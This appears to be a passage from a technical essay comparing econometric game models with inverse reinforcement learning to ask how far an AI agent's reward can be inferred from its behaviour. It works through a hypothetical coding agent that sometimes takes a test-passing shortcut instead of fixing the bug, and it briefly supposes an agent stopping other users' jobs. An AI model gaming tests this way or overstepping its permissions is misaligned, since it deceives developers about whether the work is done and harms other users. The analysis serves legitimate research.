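The two requirements remove different ambiguities. With only one set of transition probabilities, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains whatever the rivals do. The required number of policies comes from a less obvious ambiguity. A payoff component may depend on the state and the rival's action but not on the firm's own action. Such a component can influence the firm only by making some future states more attractive than others, so the firm has no reason to respond to it if its average over the rival's actions is the same in every state. For example, if the rival enters equally often in all states, a bonus that the firm gets whenever the rival enters does not affect the firm's behaviour.

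Such a component has $MB$ values. It stays hidden only if its average under each rival policy is the same in all $M$ states, which gives $M-1$ equations per policy. The observer needs enough policies that only a constant satisfies all the equations.

Liu and Lin's smallest example has two states, and the firm and its rival have two actions each. That makes eight payoffs, and the formula requires three rival policies. With one set of transition probabilities, the three policies provide six independent equations and leave two dimensions of payoffs undetermined. A second set adds a seventh independent equation, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

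The number of policies required grows quickly with the number of rivals unless the payoffs have a simpler form. With five rivals that each either enter or stay out, and at least 32 states, unrestricted payoffs require 33 policies. If each rival's presence adds its own amount to the payoff or subtracts it, seven policies are enough.

Multiple equilibria can provide this variation. If a second pair of hunters with the same payoffs both hunt hare, their record rules out both alternatives in the stag-hunt table. But the observer must be able to tell the pairs apart. Liu and Lin warn that a mixture of equilibria from different kinds of market need not be an equilibrium of any single game, so pooling the records would invalidate the calculation.

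Three policies under which a rival enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy the count, but an observer then learns very little about the payoffs. Liu and Lin prove that if all observed policies lie within a distance $\eta$ of a common centre, the strength of the weakest signal about the payoffs is at most proportional to $\eta^d$, where $d$ is the largest number of rivals whose actions matter jointly. If two rivals randomise independently and each changes its entry probability by 0.1, the part of the average that reflects their joint effect changes by only about 0.01. The amount of data must grow in proportion to $1/\eta^{2d}$, and additional transition probabilities do not help. With a tenth of the variation, the observer needs 100 times as much data for the effect of a single rival and 10,000 times as much for the joint effect of two.

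Liu and Lin applied their analysis to American Airlines, with Southwest as the rival, using US data from 2016 to 2019 on 241 routes and 2,204 combinations of route and quarter. Southwest flew in 95.4% of these combinations, which left little variation in its behaviour. To obtain different rival policies, Liu and Lin divided the markets into six groups by period and distance. With 12 states and two actions for each airline, there were 48 payoffs. Determining them up to a constant requires 47 independent equations. The data provided only 42, but these were enough to identify some payoff contrasts that depend on Southwest's presence.

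The most precisely estimated of these contrasts still had a 95% interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed choices spanned only 8.9 units. By Liu and Lin's rough calculation, narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information. The data also could not reject a model in which Southwest had no effect on American's payoffs.

The problem may be worse than these figures suggest. Liu and Lin tried five ways of defining the states, and in three of them Southwest's policy differed between the groups by no more than sampling noise would produce. The groups also differed in fuel prices and kinds of route. Some of the apparent variation in Southwest's policy may therefore come from comparing different markets, and American's payoffs may not have been the same in all of them.

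## Where the assumptions of the two traditions part

Econometricians built the core test for firms that meet in many separate markets. IRL researchers usually assume one agent that follows one policy. An AI agent matches neither case exactly, so anyone who applies the core test to it has to decide which assumptions to take from each tradition.

| Question | Econometrics of games | IRL |
|---|---|---|
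| What does the selection rule choose between? | Equilibria | Equally good actions |
| Where do the data come from? | Many independent markets | One policy, observed repeatedly |
| What can the observer not see? | Shocks whose distribution is known up to a few parameters | Nothing, or softmax noise |
| What is unknown? | A few payoff coefficients | A reward for every state and action |
| What happens in a new setting? | Payoffs stay the same, but selection may change | A new agent optimises the inferred reward |

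### Ties and equilibria

Tied actions are equally good, so how an agent breaks ties does not affect how much reward it collects. A small change in reward can also remove a tie. If a fix and a shortcut both have a reward of 1, adding 0.001 to the reward for the fix makes it the only optimal action. Rawat and Rust note that there is generically only one optimal action, so ties occur only for exceptional reward functions.

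Equilibria are more robust. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together and hunting hare together both remain equilibria if every payoff changes by less than 0.5. The two equilibria give the players different payoffs, so a researcher needs the selection rule to work out how well the players do.

The argument that ties are exceptional is weaker for an AI agent trained on a simple reward. If training gives 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, a fix and a shortcut that both pass are tied by design. But the agent may not have adopted the training reward as its objective, and even a small penalty for long answers would break the tie. Suppose the agent produces fixes twice as often as shortcuts. A developer who wrongly assumes a tie will ignore this evidence of a preference, while one who wrongly rules out a tie will see a preference where there is only a habit.

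### When preferences change over time

A single agent can face a problem much like equilibrium selection if its preferences change over time. Both traditions usually assume exponential discounting, where a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study other kinds, especially hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is $1/(1+kt)$. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does.

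In their example, with $k=1$, buying a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step later is 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth only $-16+30/2=-1$, so it would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

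Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys a gym membership and then exercises. A naive agent buys the membership expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would behave optimally and identically. Without it, the observer has to know which kind of agent it is watching before inferring anything about the reward.

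How a sophisticated agent breaks ties can also affect its earlier choices. Suppose an agent can stop now and receive 0.6, or continue. If it continues, it can take 1 at the next step or wait one more step for 2. At that next step the two options are tied, because $2/2=1$. From the start, however, taking the 1 is worth $1/2$ and waiting is worth $2/3$, so the agent should stop now if it will later take the 1, and continue if it will wait.

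Both policies are sophisticated, but they differ in value. A half-and-half mixture of them is not sophisticated, because continuing would then be worth only 0.58 and the agent should always stop. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen under hyperbolic discounting. Under exponential discounting, any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal, so the problem does not arise. But the problem in this example still depends on an exact tie and disappears if the reward for waiting rises slightly.

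To get a single prediction, Skalse and Abate assume that the agent divides its choices evenly between tied actions. An econometrician would call this a selection rule, and in the example it makes the agent stop.

### Many markets or many copies

Econometric methods often treat the data as a random sample, as Kaido and Molinari do. Each market has its own costs, and its firms may have their own rule for selecting an equilibrium. A developer can run thousands of copies of a coding agent, but they all have the same weights and probably the same selection rule. Running more copies makes the observed frequencies more precise but doesn't show what the agent would do under a different rule.

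The core test remains valid because it allows any selection rule, including one that all copies share. But a shared rule makes predictions riskier. If each market has its own rule, a change in one market barely affects the total, but a new system prompt could change the rule for every copy at once. In the hidden-menu model of the coding agent, $\theta$ is the probability that the shortcut ranks second, and so the largest share of shortcuts that any selection rule can produce. If $\theta=0.5$, a change of prompt could raise the share from 30% to 50%. Values of $\theta$ up to 0.9 fit the record, so the developer cannot rule out a rise to 90%.

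Copies of an agent also let researchers repeat the same task many times, which economists cannot do with markets. Suppose the drawback $u$ of the shortcut depends only on the task, while the actions the agent considers may vary from run to run. Each task then has one prediction set, either {fix, shortcut} or {fix, ask}. If repeated runs produce at least one shortcut in 50% of tasks and at least one question in 20%, then $\theta$ lies between 0.5 and 0.8, even though the overall record is still 60/30/10. The model is wrong if the agent takes the shortcut in one run of a task and asks in another.

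Learning how $u$ varies requires data from different tasks. A thousand runs of one task involve only one value of $u$, so they reveal almost nothing about its variation.

### What the observer cannot see

Kaido and Molinari assume that the latent variable $u$ has a distribution known up to a few parameters, and that the distribution does not depend on the observed conditions. The second assumption could easily fail for a coding agent. For example, long bug reports may describe harder bugs, so a developer who groups tasks by report length should let the distribution of $u$ differ between groups. Kaido and Molinari's method allows this if the researcher specifies how the distribution changes.

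IRL usually assumes either that the observer sees everything relevant or that choices follow the softmax formula. The randomness in this formula can be attributed to unseen shocks or to an agent that values randomness itself. Rawat and Rust describe two other interpretations. An early Bayesian version of IRL treats the randomness as error, and economists have derived the formula for a one-time choice in which learning about the options takes effort.

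The interpretation of randomness in an agent's choices matters when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent chooses between A, which leads to a single option worth 1, and B, which leads to ten options worth 0.9 each, with a temperature of 0.1 and no discounting. If the randomness comes from shocks, the agent can expect at least one of the ten options to turn out well, so B is worth $0.9+0.1\log 10\approx 1.13$ and the agent chooses it 79% of the time. The numbers are the same if the agent values randomness. If the randomness is error, extra options add no value, so B is worth 0.9 and the agent chooses it only 27% of the time. An observer who saw the agent choose B 79% of the time and wrongly attributed the randomness to error would infer that each of the ten options is worth 1.13.

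The developer of a language model knows its sampling temperature, but this does not remove an unknown. The model scores every possible next piece of text, and the temperature determines how strongly the sampler favours high scores. The randomness from sampling enters after the model has computed its scores, so it is not a shock to the reward of any option.

If the coding agent's choice is a single draw from a softmax over three scores, halving the sampling temperature changes the probabilities from 60/30/10 to about 78/20/2 percent. A developer who kept $\lambda=1$ in the softmax formula would conclude that the advantage of a fix over a shortcut had doubled from 0.69 to 1.39, although the agent's weights had not changed. Halving $\lambda$ as well keeps the estimate at 0.69, but that does not show that the scores measure reward. A model trained only to predict text also has scores, and those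 scores reflect which text is likely to come next.

### A few coefficients or a free reward

Economists usually describe payoffs with a small number of coefficients, whereas IRL often allows a separate reward for every state and action or uses a large neural network. Rawat and Rust report that the developers of one IRL model for Google Maps estimated its 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. For recommending routes, it did not matter whether other parameter values would have fitted the trips equally well.

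If the reward is unrestricted, we can't test an assumption about how the agent chooses by checking whether the model fits the behaviour, because some reward always makes it fit. Under exact optimality, a reward of zero everywhere does this, and under softmax choice, the logarithm of the policy does.

A reward model with few coefficients can fail to fit the observed behaviour. Suppose the coding agent's reward depends only on whether the tests pass and how much effort the action takes, with an effort of 1 for a fix, 0.2 for a shortcut and 0 for asking. A fix and a shortcut both pass the tests, so they differ only in effort. Under softmax choice, an agent that dislikes effort would take the shortcut at least as often as it fixes the bug, which contradicts the 60/30/10 record. The agent may value working code, which neither feature measures, or softmax choice may be the wrong model, for instance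 because the agent often overlooks the shortcut.

### Taking a reward to a new setting

Economists estimate payoffs largely to predict what people will do under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated what car owners wanted under that tax and used the estimates to predict behaviour under lower taxes, for which there was little past data. In a model with several equilibria, such a prediction also requires an assumption about how the selection among them will change. Kaido and Molinari point out that a policy may affect which firm enters a market when only one can do so profitably.

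IRL often trains a new agent on the inferred reward, so the original agent's selection rule has no further role.

These choices lead to very different predictions. Suppose that $\theta=0.5$ in the hidden-menu model and that the share of shortcuts is 30%. Stricter reviews then make every shortcut worth 0.1 less, so $\theta$ falls to 0.4.

| Assumption about selection | Predicted share of shortcuts |
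|---|---|
| The agent overlooks the fix at the same rate for each prediction set | 24% |
| The agent overlooks the fix in exactly the same tasks | 20% to 30% |
| The agent may overlook the fix in any tasks | 0% to 40% |
| A new agent considers every action and takes the best | 0% |

All four rows use the same reward. Even "the selection rule stays the same" can mean two things here, because the record does not show which tasks made the agent overlook the fix.

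Training a new agent avoids this question but makes the result depend entirely on the inferred reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which the designers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot trained by imitating an expert failed completely, because the reward implicit in its training reflected how a body with four working legs moves. The robot learned to crawl when it was trained on a reward from another method, which tries to separate the reward from potential shaping. That method's guarantee holds only if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state.

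### How much error a behavioural model can tolerate

No behavioural model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless under two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

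| Assumed behavioural model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Softmax choice as error | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong temperature |
| Softmax choice with soft values | No simple description | Wrong temperature |

The second row is encouraging because a developer who assumes this form of softmax choice will correctly conclude that a fix is best as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. The developer may still misjudge how much better the fix is. Hidden menus can violate even this weak condition, because an agent that overlooks the best action in most tasks will take some other action more often.

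The tolerance also holds only if the observer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models tolerates any error in either. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means opposite, ignoring differences that do not affect the ranking of policies. A slightly wrong discount factor can put the true and inferred rewards about 0.5 apart, which means they are nearly unrelated. Even if the observer infers the reward with the correct discount factor, using that reward with a slightly different discount factor can raise the distance to 1.

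The earlier two-state world shows how this can happen. The original reward is 1 for staying in R and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0.9. Shaping it with a potential of −200 at R gives 0 for staying in L, −180 for moving to R, 21 for staying in R and 200 for moving back to L. At this discount factor, an agent with either reward moves to R and stays there. If the discount factor is 0.89, an agent with the original reward still does so, but an agent with the shaped reward leaves R and stays in L, because staying in R for ever is worth about 191 and leaving is worth 200.

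This reversal requires large rewards that almost cancel out. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses at most 1.9 by taking one wrong action, even though individual rewards reach 200. If an observer has good reason to think that rewards are not that much larger than these losses, they can rule out the shaped reward. Skalse and Abate's result covers every possible reward, so it describes the worst case.

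Skalse and Abate's 2025 paper extends the problem to other kinds of discounting. If two discount functions give the next step different weights relative to the present, then in almost any environment, rewards that produce the same behaviour under one can produce different behaviour under the other. This result does not cover hyperbolic discounting with $k=1/9$ and exponential discounting with $\gamma=0.9$, because both give the next step a weight of 0.9. But they weight later steps differently, and Skalse and Abate show that this causes the same problem in some environments.

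Small errors in the observed policy can also change which action the inferred reward ranks highest. If an agent fixes the bug in 33.4% of tasks and takes each of the other two actions in 33.3%, softmax choice implies that a fix is best. A shift of 0.2 percentage points from fixes to shortcuts makes the shortcut best. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can rule out such reversals, but they note that their proof uses rewards very close to zero, which leave the agent almost indifferent. The agent in the 60/30/10 record is far from indifferent.

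### Telling a preference from a mistake

These results assume that the observer at least roughly knows how the agent chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an observer who must infer the agent's reward and rationality together. They represent an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, an algorithm that turns a reward into a policy. Many combinations produce the same policy. For example, an agent that pursues its reward competently behaves exactly like one that has the opposite reward and always does the worst it can by that reward. A reward of zero also fits if the planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

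Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because these combinations of planner and reward predict the same behaviour everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations cannot separate the true combination from others that would lead to very bad decisions. For example, reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a minus sign in each, so the result is hardly more complex than the original. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot provide.

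A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, draws a comparison with scientific theories, where it does not matter in practice which of two theories we use if they make exactly the same predictions. The same is true for a developer who only wants to predict what the coding agent will do. But a developer who trains a new agent on the inferred reward would get opposite results from the two explanations.

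The core test avoids this impossibility only because it assumes the prediction sets. In the hidden-menu model, the agent never takes the action it values least. The 60/30/10 record fits equally well if all the rewards have the opposite sign and the agent never takes the action it values most, although most people would find this second account less plausible.

One possible response is to learn the behavioural model from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model and the reward in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties. Learning the model also requires outside information, such as tasks where the agent's reward is already known. Without such information, the original ambiguity returns.

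A second response is that an imperfect behavioural model can still be useful. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Skalse and Abate's own result on softmax choice also supports this response. If the environment and discount factor are known, assuming that the agent takes its best action most often is enough to recover the optimal policies. This assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is weak. Their theorem therefore shows that some normative assumption is necessary, but not that it must be strong.

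### Empty sets and small sets

An empty identified set does not show which assumption is false. A small set is even harder to interpret, because it can come from either informative data or a wrong model.

Suppose a developer applies the hidden-menu model to two kinds of task and assumes that $\theta$ is the same in both, when it is actually 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. In the first kind, the agent takes the shortcut in 55% of tasks and asks in 5%, so $\theta$ must lie between 0.55 and 0.95. In the second, it takes the shortcut in 10% of tasks. The table shows how the result depends on how often the agent asks in the second kind.

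| Questions in the second kind of task | Interval from the second kind alone | Interval from both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 to 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| 43% | 0.10 to 0.57 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| 46% | 0.10 to 0.54 | Empty |

The true values are compatible with every row. The middle row has the narrowest interval, but only because the two kinds of task almost contradict each other, and the interval contains neither true value.

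Sampling error can hide the contradiction in the last row. With 1,000 tasks of each kind, loosening the two conflicting limits by 1.96 standard errors each gives an interval from about 0.52 to 0.57. The developer would see a precise estimate instead of an empty set. Kaido and Molinari cite work by Andrews and Kwon showing that this is a general problem, because statistical tests often fail to detect that a model is wrong.

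Kaido and Molinari's method replaces the identified set with the pseudo-true set, which is never empty. For each candidate, the method finds the distribution in the core that is closest to the observed one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over the observed outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the observed probability to the model's. The candidates with the smallest divergence form the pseudo-true set. If the model is correct, the smallest divergence is zero and the pseudo-true set equals the identified set.

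An entry game illustrates the method. It has two kinds of market, which differ in how much competition hurts the firms. In the first kind, the model requires both firms to enter in exactly 25% of markets. In the second, the effects of competition are unknown. With the correct labels, the identified set is a curve of possible pairs of effects, where each pair has one effect per firm.

Now suppose 1% of markets in the data have the wrong label, and both firms really enter 9% of markets of the second kind. The observed share in the first kind falls from 25% to 24.84%, which no parameter value can explain, so the identified set is empty. Any positive rate of wrong labels empties the identified set. The pseudo-true set keeps the shape of the original curve and moves only slightly. For example, if competition has the same effect on both firms, the estimated effect is −0.697 instead of the true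 −0.7.

Kaido and Molinari's confidence sets cover each value in the pseudo-true set with the chosen probability in large samples, even if the model is wrong, but there is no such guarantee for the true value. In the coding example with 46% questions and equally many tasks of each kind, the pseudo-true set is the single value 0.545, which is the best compromise between the two kinds of task but is far from both 0.8 and 0.3. The method works well in the entry game because the labels are nearly right, whereas here the assumption of a common $\theta$ is badly wrong.

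Outer regions are safe to use if the model is correct. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (Kédagni, Li and Mourifié, 2021) shows that this no longer holds when the data refute the model. One developer might use only the shortcuts in the first kind of task and conclude that $\theta$ is at least 0.55, while another might use only the questions in the second kind and conclude that it is at most 0.54. These results contradict each other, but neither developer notices that anything is wrong because neither result is empty.

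Kédagni and his co-authors prove that such contradictory pairs exist for a wide class of refuted models, including many that use Artstein's inequalities, provided that each inequality on its own leaves some values possible. In a simpler class of models, each subgroup of the data puts a lower and an upper limit on the same number. If the highest lower limit exceeds the lowest upper limit, a researcher who averages the limits across subgroups can get any single value between the two, depending on the weights, so a very precise result may reflect only the choice of weights.

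Their remedy is to drop just enough assumptions for the rest to agree with the data, and to report every value allowed by at least one way of doing this. In the coding example, the developer can drop the limit from the shortcuts in the first kind of task, which leaves 0.10 to 0.54, or the limit from the questions in the second, which leaves 0.55 to 0.95. Together, these ranges exclude little, but they contain both true values.

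## Narrowing the set and using what remains

Watching the agent under different conditions can shrink the set of rewards that fit its behaviour. If that is impossible or too expensive, a developer may still be able to make some predictions or decisions without knowing the exact reward.

### A second environment removes potential shaping

Under softmax choice, behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping. Shaping depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so a shaped reward that fits in one environment usually fails in another. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the exception, in which the ambiguity remains because shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another in the second.

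To check for this, take an agent with the same reward in two environments, with transition matrices $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Each policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value function, $v_1$ or $v_2$. Setting the two formulas equal gives

$$(I-\gamma_1P^1_a)\,v_1-(I-\gamma_2P^2_a)\,v_2=\lambda\,(\log\pi^2_a-\log\pi^1_a)\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

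where $\pi^i_a$ lists the probability of action $a$ in each state of environment $i$. These are $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if only constant functions make the left-hand side zero. The constant always remains, because adding the same number to every reward never changes behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that is easy to check on a computer:

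$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

They also proved that the condition is necessary.

The two-state world satisfies this condition if "stay" and "move" swap effects at L in the second environment. The actions at R work as before, so the potentials for the two environments must be equal at both states. At L, "stay" used to lead to L and now leads to R, so its shaping term is the same in both environments only if the potential has the same value at L and R. The only remaining ambiguity in the reward is therefore an additive constant.

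A second discount factor can have the same effect without any change in the transitions. It changes the weight of future rewards in $Q$ but not the immediate reward, which lets the observer separate the two. Rolland and colleagues show that this works if the actions differ enough in where they lead. The differences $P_{a_1}-P_{a_2},\dots,P_{a_1}-P_{a_{|A|}}$, stacked in one matrix, must have rank $|S|-1$. A developer could change the discount factor by telling the agent that every step has a 10% chance of being the last. If the agent believes this and expects no reward after the end, it gives the next step 0.9 times its former weight.

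A known deadline can even make one environment enough. Cao and colleagues prove this for rewards that are the same at every step, if the observer knows the reward for finishing and the agent's actions can take it through the states in varied enough ways. In the two-state world, two steps are enough. At the last step the future no longer matters, so the agent's choices show the differences between the immediate rewards in each state. One step earlier, its choice between staying and moving also shows how much more one state is worth than the other.

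Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. Rolland and colleagues consider state variables, such as the weather, that evolve independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. If the state includes such a variable, the reward cannot be identified up to a constant, however many agents are observed. An agent that gets a bonus on sunny days behaves exactly like one that does not, because neither can affect the weather. The missing information is harmless until the agent can influence the variable. For example, a coding agent's preference for lightly loaded servers might affect its behaviour only once it has permission to stop other users' jobs.

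### How different the environments must be

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. When the policies are estimated, the condition can hold and still be of little use. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect which state it goes to next. In the second, one action in one state affects this slightly. The rank condition holds, but the agent acts at random in the first environment and almost at random in the second, so the opposite reward fits both policies almost perfectly.

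In a third environment, the agent chooses whether to leave the good state, and the bad state always leads back to the good one. At a temperature of 1, the original agent leaves the good state 34% of the time, while an agent trained on the opposite reward leaves it 64% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles. The shaping functions of each environment form a linear space, and both spaces contain the constants. The angles between the remaining directions measure how different the environments are. When an angle is small, the spaces are like two nearly parallel lines, whose crossing point moves a long way if one line shifts slightly. In the two-state world, the swap at L gives an angle of 56 degrees. If the actions at L swapped effects only 1% of the time, the rank would be the same but the angle would be about half a degree.

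If two environments differ enough by this measure, and the agent's behaviour in both is nearly optimal under the inferred reward, then that reward transfers to any other transition probabilities with a small loss. With only one environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee transfer only when the transition probabilities change slightly.

### Choosing what to observe

Amin and Singh show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can design the environments needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as far as behaviour can reveal it. The reward's scale and additive constant remain unknown. The result assumes that the agent is exactly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state.

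Suppose the agent chooses between reaching a given state for sure and a lottery between the best and worst states. Its choice shows whether it values the state more or less than the lottery, so a well-chosen lottery probability halves the range of possible values for the state. Ten such choices reduce the range to about a thousandth of its original size.

In practice, the observer may have only a fixed list of environments to choose from. Amin and Singh show that in this case, a greedy method that always picks the most informative environment next is close to optimal.

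Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to softmax agents and finite data in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm first goes through all the environments in turn to estimate the weights roughly, then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of observed trajectories. The rate depends on the number of unknown weights that behaviour can reveal, not on the number of environments. An environment outside the list may have an additional loss that no amount of data removes, because it depends on parts of the reward that never mattered in the listed environments.

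One experiment used 100 random mazes with rewards at three goals. When an algorithm actively chose each maze, 20 trajectories gave the same worst-case loss as 100 trajectories from going through the mazes in turn. The algorithm often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. These mazes were informative because the agent's random wandering showed that every non-goal square had the same reward.

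The advantage of active choice depends on which environments are on the list. Villin and colleagues also generated sets of ten random environments and tested the inferred reward on 1,000 new ones. When the ten differed unevenly, the worst loss was 0.126 with active choice, 0.196 with taking turns and 0.244 with a single environment. When all ten were about equally different, active choice hardly helped (0.029 against 0.032). In both experiments, the algorithm did best without its first phase, although the guarantee requires that phase.

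For the coding agent, changing the menu would help more than changing the transitions, because shaping only adds a constant and the uncertainty under the hidden-menu model is about $\theta$, the probability that the shortcut is better than asking. The developer could set up tasks in which the agent can only take the shortcut or ask. An agent that considers at least two actions must then consider both, and it takes the shortcut exactly when that is better, so the share of shortcuts estimates $\theta$ directly. After 200 such tasks, the developer would know $\theta$ to within about 7 percentage points. With the original tasks, the developer could only place it between 0.3 and 0.9, however many the agent completed.

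This requires that removing the fix does not change the value of the other two actions. It might, for example, if the user's answer is more useful when the agent can't fix the bug alone.

### Predictions without a single reward

Before running any new tasks, the developer can work out what each behavioural model predicts for them from the 60/30/10 record.

| Actions available | Exact optimality | Softmax choice | Hidden menus |
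|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or ask | 0–100% shortcuts | 75% shortcuts | 30–90% shortcuts |
| Fix or shortcut | 0–100% fixes | 67% fixes | 100% fixes |
| Fix or ask | 0–100% fixes | 86% fixes | 100% fixes |

If the agent is exactly optimal, it must be indifferent between all three actions, so optimality doesn't predict how it will choose when one is removed. Under softmax choice, removing one action leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged, so probabilities of 30% and 10% become 75% and 25%.

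The hidden-menu model gives a range for the first kind of task but a single answer for the other two. In those, the agent considers both actions and prefers the fix, whatever $\theta$ is. The tasks with a fix and a shortcut are therefore the strictest test of the model, because taking the shortcut even once would refute it. In the tasks without a fix, the model would be refuted only if the share of shortcuts was below 30% or above 90%.

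The range from 30% to 90% also holds under weaker assumptions than the model used to derive it. It depends only on how often the shortcut ranks second, so the drawback $u$ need not be uniformly distributed. It even holds for an agent that considers every action and whose values vary between tasks in some unknown way. That agent would still take the shortcut in the 30% of tasks where it does so now, and would still ask in 10%. In the 60% where it now fixes the bug, it could do either. Softmax choice narrows this range to 75% by assuming a particular distribution for the variation.

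In tasks with several steps, some predictions are the same for every reward in the softmax set. If the developer adds a known bonus to certain actions without changing the transitions or the discount factor, two rewards that differed by shaping still differ by the same shaping, so they predict the same new policy. If the transitions change, the predictions can differ, as they did after the swap at L. Economists have studied which predictions of this kind the data can determine for a single decision-maker. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, cite several such papers, including one by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues.

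### Worst case, average or arbitrary choice

Sometimes the rewards in the set disagree and the developer has to act anyway. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that methods which pick one fitting reward neither justify this choice nor estimate how much it might cost. They propose to choose the option $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss:

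$$\min_x\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The loss depends on the purpose. It might be the error in a prediction, or the reward that a policy gives up compared with the best one.

For predicting a number, the rule gives the midpoint between the lowest and highest values in the set, and the worst-case error is half the distance between them. For the tasks without a fix, the developer would predict 60% shortcuts and be wrong by at most 30 percentage points. An arbitrary $\theta$ from the set could be wrong by up to 60 points.

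Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm estimates how much more reward one policy earns than another. They illustrate it with a simulated driver on a three-lane road who values three kinds of object there. Across the rewards that fit six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, the difference between two policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could have been off by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

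The estimate had the right sign, but the range includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy Alice preferred. The worst-case error shows this uncertainty, and Lazzati and Metelli suggest collecting more feedback when the error is too large.

They also prove that the algorithm's loss exceeds the smallest worst-case loss by at most $\epsilon$, using a number of samples that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires some reward to satisfy every constraint with some slack. No reward can do this if the observer requires a demonstrator to be exactly optimal, because no policy can outperform an optimal one. The guarantee therefore applies to demonstrators only if the observer allows them to be somewhat suboptimal, which also made the feasible set stable under sampling error.

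In a second paper, the same authors argue that worst-case rules can be too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) add two other objections in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Using the worst-case rule to find the best policy for a new environment is computationally hard in general. The rule also needs limits on the size of the rewards, since the loss could otherwise be infinite, and it is unclear how the choice of limits affects the result. They recommend minimising the average loss over the set instead.

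The coding agent shows how the rules can differ. Suppose the developer builds a second agent for tasks that have no possible fix and wants it to serve the first agent's reward. The second agent can't observe $u$, so it can only compare the shortcut's average value, $\theta-0.5$, with the value of asking, which is 0. The table lists the loss per task under each rule, where the average weights every $\theta$ from 0.3 to 0.9 equally.

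| Rule | What the second agent does | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary member, here $\theta=0.4$ | Always asks | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | Takes the shortcut in two thirds of tasks | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Smallest average loss | Always takes the shortcut | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Here the worst-case rule doubles the average loss to reduce the worst loss by a third. Whether that is too cautious depends on how bad a mistake would be, and on whether the developer has any reason to give the values of $\theta$ equal weight.

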